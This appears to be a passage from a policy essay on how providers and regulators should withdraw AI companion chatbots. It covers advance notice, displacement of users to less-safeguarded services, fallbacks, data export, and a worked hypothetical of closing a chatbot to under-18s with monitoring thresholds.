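The only experiment on advance notice is small. *No Time to Say Goodbye* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) had 26 people talk to an AI companion, then ended the interaction either suddenly or after a warning. Those who were warned felt less loss, and the largest difference was in sadness. If warnings had no effect, a difference that large would appear only about 1% of the time. The warning had no measurable commercial cost.

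Strongly attached participants seemed to benefit most from a warning, which reduced their sense of loss by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.81 for the others. But dividing 26 people by both warning and attachment leaves about six or seven in each group, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment also measured feelings and did not track whether people moved to other services, so it supports giving notice to reduce distress but can't show that notice reduces displacement.

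Notice of a withdrawal is of little use if people can't act on it. Moxie was a companion robot for children aged five to ten that depended on the servers of its maker, Embodied. *Rip Moxie* (2026), a study of the company's public statements and users' reactions online, found that Embodied had no organised way of helping families through the robot's final days, so parents had to deal with the emotional and technical consequences themselves.

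Do and colleagues class Moxie among the better-handled closures because Embodied announced the shutdown in advance and offered OpenMoxie, which keeps a robot running by connecting it to a server that its owner runs. But OpenMoxie worked only on robots that had installed a particular update before Embodied's servers closed on 30 January 2025, according to Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die*, and many owners may have missed the update. Before the last day, a provider should count how many users have taken the necessary steps, which is much more informative than how many received the announcement.

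Character.AI reduced under-18s' access gradually. Fortune (2025) reported that the company gave them 27 days' notice of the ban and limited them to two hours of chat a day, a limit it said would fall in the following weeks. It also gave them lists of other teen forums and mental health resources. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids in Wake of Chatbot Ban*, Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the ban but warned that the weeks after it could be dangerous, because some suicidal behaviour has been linked to the abrupt loss of a companion. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media wanted a slower reduction and direct help in reaching clinicians. Neither cites evidence on how long the reduction should take.

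### What notice costs when the danger is urgent

During a notice period, the service continues to cause harm at its usual rate or faster. A customer with automated software can send a month's requests in a few days and save the answers. If a developer announces that it will remove an open-weight model from its download page, people who want the model will download it first, and the removal won't affect their copies.

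People with AI companions also use the time before a shutdown to prepare a move. Soulmate's users had about a week, and most of those Banks questioned saved their companion's personality to recreate it elsewhere. According to Futurism, one user, Mike Hepp, questioned his companion after learning of the shutdown and used the answers to build an imitation on the companion app Kindroid.

A short calculation can set a limit on notice. Let S be the monthly harm rate after a sudden closure, A the rate after an announced one and h₀ the rate while the service is open. An announced closure causes harm at rate h₀ during the notice and at rate A from then on, while a sudden closure causes harm at rate S from the start. Notice reduces total harm if

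**length of notice < period considered × (S − A) ÷ (h₀ − A)**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that harm per month is 5 while the service runs (h₀), 3 after a sudden withdrawal (S) and 2.5 after an announced one (A), and that the planner counts harm over six months. Giving notice then reduces total harm if the notice period is shorter than 1.2 months. If users stock up and double their use during the notice, h₀ becomes 10 and the limit falls to 12 days. If attackers have found a way past the safeguards and h₀ is 50, the limit is less than two days. If notice does not improve where people go, S equals A and the limit is zero.

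The provider can also shut off the dangerous function at once and give notice before withdrawing the rest. A cap on daily use during the notice period limits how much users can stock up.

### What to leave in place

The argument for a fallback is that most users want to carry on with what they were doing. Programmers who lost Fable 5 still had Opus 4.8, and their output hardly changed. A fallback works less well when people were attached to the service that was withdrawn. One former user of Doubao's companions told Fortune (2026) that the app ByteDance offered instead was not the same.

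A provider with several acceptable models may displace fewer users if it lets them choose a fallback instead of assigning one. According to The Decoder, Lai's study of the protests over GPT-4o found that the decisive trigger was that users could no longer pick their model, and that neither attachment nor dependence at work fully explained the protests.

Data transfer is harder to judge. A researcher interviewed by Sixth Tone wants platforms to let users save memories, move characters and mourn them. In Do and colleagues' list, 22 of the 30 disruptions came with no practical help. Help in the other eight included conversation exports, refunds and temporary access to an old model. Character.AI, which may still close, already lets users download their data, but it promises advance warning only to subscribers whose paid features would change, according to *An Update on Character.ai*.

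However, an exported history makes it easier to rebuild the companion on any service, including one with few safeguards. People in *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of users in relationships with AI companions, moved their companions by copying memory logs and custom instructions into a new platform. One said that a companion moved from ChatGPT to Grok talked much as before, "maybe a little less poetic".

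Refusing to export data probably wouldn't stop users from taking their conversations to another service, since they can copy the text by hand. It would mainly hurt users who only want a keepsake. A reasonable compromise is to let everyone download a readable archive, but offer a working transfer only to the provider's own fallback or to a service that has done well in tests. No study has measured whether exports increase displacement.

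A chatbot's replies can also affect whether users move elsewhere. Many participants in *Large Language Lovers* said their companion had encouraged the move, but when one Soulmate user asked hers whether to recreate it elsewhere, it told her not to. Before announcing a closure, a provider should test its chatbot's replies to users about it.

### One provider or the whole category

Closing one service leaves its rivals open. After Pornhub blocked access in some US states, two rivals took almost all the displaced time. A rule for the whole category would reduce this movement, but it would take longer to make, cover services that may have caused no harm, and fail to reach models that people run on their own computers.

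China's rules on AI companions took effect for all companies at once, but Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told Fortune she doubted they would do much to hold the business back, since companies were already working on alternatives.

A single provider can't impose a rule on its competitors. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates praised the company's decision, while others questioned its age checks and asked what it would do about chatbot harms more broadly. Before it closes, a provider can give regulators its evidence of harm and tell the services its users are most likely to move to that they should expect vulnerable new users.

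### An end date or none

Most Brazilians who joined Bluesky during the block of X seem to have gone back to X when the block ended, and users who know that a service will return in two weeks have less reason to set up a new one. But the provider has to meet the date it announces, and a repair may take longer than expected. A provider that can't name a date can publish the conditions for reopening, as Italy's regulator did for ChatGPT.

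A provider should tell users clearly when a shutdown is permanent. *"Death" of a Chatbot* examined Reddit posts about the loss of AI companions and found that people who thought a change was reversible got stuck in repeated attempts to undo it, while people who had ended the relationship themselves showed more sense of closure. Those who chose to leave were probably readier to do so, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a provider loses little by letting each user pick their own last day within the notice period.

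Hope that a companion will return may keep people from settling on a worse service, but it may also prolong their distress. GPT-4o's users had already persuaded OpenAI to restore the model once, so they had good reason to wait and campaign when the company withdrew it again.

### Displacement as a reason not to withdraw

Some people argue that a provider or regulator should not withdraw a service if its users will only go somewhere worse, as Slingshot did about Ash. In a strong version of the argument, the people most likely to suffer or cause harm have the most reason to look for a substitute, and the services that refuse least suit them best. Once they leave, the old provider can't notice a crisis, close an attacker's account or improve its safeguards for them. Careful companies would also lose customers to careless ones, and ordinary users would lose something useful. A withdrawal could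 then raise total harm even if most users stopped rather than switched to another service.

Ambrose opposes banning chatbots for all minors, as well as time limits and compulsory age checks for all users, mainly because of what children would lose and the poor record of similar rules for social media. This objection is broader than displacement, and would hold even if every child stopped using chatbots instead of switching to another service.

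One reply to the displacement argument is that users rarely shift all of their activity to worse services. When adult sites restricted access in US states, only half the time people stopped spending on them moved to unchecked sites. Parler's closure is the main exception. Displacement therefore counts more heavily against a withdrawal the closer the share reaching worse services comes to the break-even share. The argument also fails as a general rule, because Anand's teen protections drove users away too, and few people would conclude that a chatbot should have no protections for teenagers.

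Another reply is that a provider is responsible for its own product. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls on Congress to give chatbot companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors. On this view, a company whose product endangers children can't defend itself by pointing to a worse one.

But a company can also foresee that users will move to worse services, so the same principle should oblige it to close carefully. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, 2025) surveyed 72 Americans about Moxie and found that they assigned responsibility jointly to the company, parents, developers and government. They disagreed sharply about whether the service should have continued. Torney complained that Character.AI was ending the chats without supporting the children who had come to depend on them.

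Much of the disagreement is about which harms to count. A regulator is responsible for total harm, so it has to include harm on other services. A company may reasonably give more weight to harm that its own product causes. The two could therefore reach different decisions from the same diversion ratios without either being wrong.

Another argument for withdrawing a service is that one withdrawal can lead to rules for the whole industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation, using Character.AI as its main example, accepts that teenagers may drift to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents knowing, and argues that this is a reason for binding rules across the industry. Ambrose counted nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in US states by August 2026. But lawsuits and deaths were already pushing legislators to act, and nobody has shown that Character.AI's withdrawal produced any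 of the bills. A planner shouldn't count future rules as a benefit unless a regulator has committed to them.

### The procedure

1. Name the harm, and test how often it occurs on the service and on the destinations its users are likely to reach.
2. Calculate the change in harm for the narrowest step that addresses the problem, and then for a full withdrawal. Use a high and a low share for stopping.
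3. Work out the break-even share against the best alternative, which may be a narrower step rather than doing nothing.
4. Set the length of notice. If the danger is urgent, shut off the dangerous function now.
5. Make sure the fallback works, and check what the chatbot tells users about the closure.
6. Save the records of past use and recruit a panel before the cut-off, with a separate group for users whom monitoring has flagged as being at risk.
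7. Write down the thresholds, and give one named person the authority to act on them.

| When | Figures to watch | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Accounts returning through VPNs or false ages | Above the planned share | Tighten the checks |
| First day | Use of the fallback | Below half the planned share | Fix access and contact users again |
| First day | Messages to support staff that mention self-harm | Twice the normal number | Add trained staff and phone contacts |
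| First week | Share of the panel on less-safeguarded services | Above the break-even share | Improve the fallback, but don't reverse yet |
| First week | The same share among flagged users | Above their own break-even share | Contact them directly |
| Three months | Share still on less-safeguarded services | Whole margin of error above the break-even share | Reopen with restrictions |
| Three months | Share who stopped and have since resumed elsewhere | Enough to push the total past the break-even point | Recalculate, and reconsider the closure |

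These thresholds are judgements that no study has tested. The first-week response does not go as far as reversing the withdrawal, because many people who try a new service soon leave it.

Some signs of failure won't appear in the averages. Guides to bypassing the block may spread on user forums, or other services may report incidents involving people who have just joined them. Another sign is that the provider cites the drop in its own usage as proof of success because it has no other figures.

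### A chatbot closing to under-18s

Suppose a companion chatbot has 200,000 users under 18 (all numbers here and below are invented). Tests suggest a harm rate of 6 per 100,000 users a month, where harm means a crisis that a chatbot, or the loss of one, makes worse. The company considers closing the chatbot that night, or closing it after two weeks with a restricted teen version and better age checks.

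| Destination | Harms per 100,000 a month | Share if it closes tonight | Share if it closes in two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistants | 4 | 30% | 30% |
| Unfiltered companion sites | 15 | 25% | 12% |
| The adult version, through a false age | 9 | 20% | 8% |
| The teen version | 1 | – | 25% |
| Stopping | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| Total harm rate | | 7.0 | 4.2 |

Closing that night would raise the rate from 6 to 7. The company also considers keeping the chat open to teenagers but removing romantic role-play and adding crisis referral. It expects 80% of them to stay, at a rate of 4, 10% to go to unfiltered sites and 10% to stop, which gives an overall rate of 4.8.

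Over three months, there would be 36 harms among the 200,000 users if the company did nothing, 42 if it closed the service that night, and about 29 if it only imposed the restrictions. Imposing the restrictions immediately and closing two weeks later would reduce the total to about 26, so the company chooses that plan. If some of the users expected to stop went to unfiltered sites instead, closing after two weeks would no longer be better than the restrictions alone once about 16% of users were on those sites.

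During the two weeks, an outside firm recruits 1,500 of the teenagers with their parents' consent. This panel will miss children whose parents don't know they use the chatbot, and Torney says many parents don't know.

On the first day, 9% of the accounts reappear with an adult's date of birth, slightly above the planned 8%, so the company tightens its checks. Only 10% open the teen version, less than half the planned share. The company contacts users again and lets them bring their saved characters into the new version's stories. After a week, 18% of the panel is using unfiltered sites, with a margin of error of about 2 points. That is above the break-even share, so the company improves the teen version further and offers phone calls with counsellors, but it doesn't reopen the withdrawn service.

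After three months, 32% of users are on general assistants, 11% on unfiltered sites, 12% on the adult version and 20% on the teen version, and 25% have stopped. The harm rate is 4.5, below the 4.8 expected from the restrictions alone. Because more teenagers than planned are using false ages, the break-even share for unfiltered sites has fallen to just over 13%. The panel estimates that 11% of users are on those sites, but the true share could be as high as 12.6%, so the closure narrowly passes.

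The company also checks the 2,000 teenagers its monitoring had flagged, who account for about half of all the harm. The outside firm reaches 300 of them and finds 13% on unfiltered sites. If the rest are spread over the other destinations in the same proportions as other users, the closure does worse than the restrictions once the share on unfiltered sites passes about 14%. That threshold is within the margin of error, which runs from 9% to 17%.

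The company keeps the chat closed for another three months and prioritizes a larger count of the flagged group. It also works on the false ages. If it halves that 12% and those teenagers move to the teen version, the overall rate falls to about 4.0. If the larger count puts the flagged group clearly above 14%, the company will reopen the restricted chat, though some of the teenagers who left may not come back.
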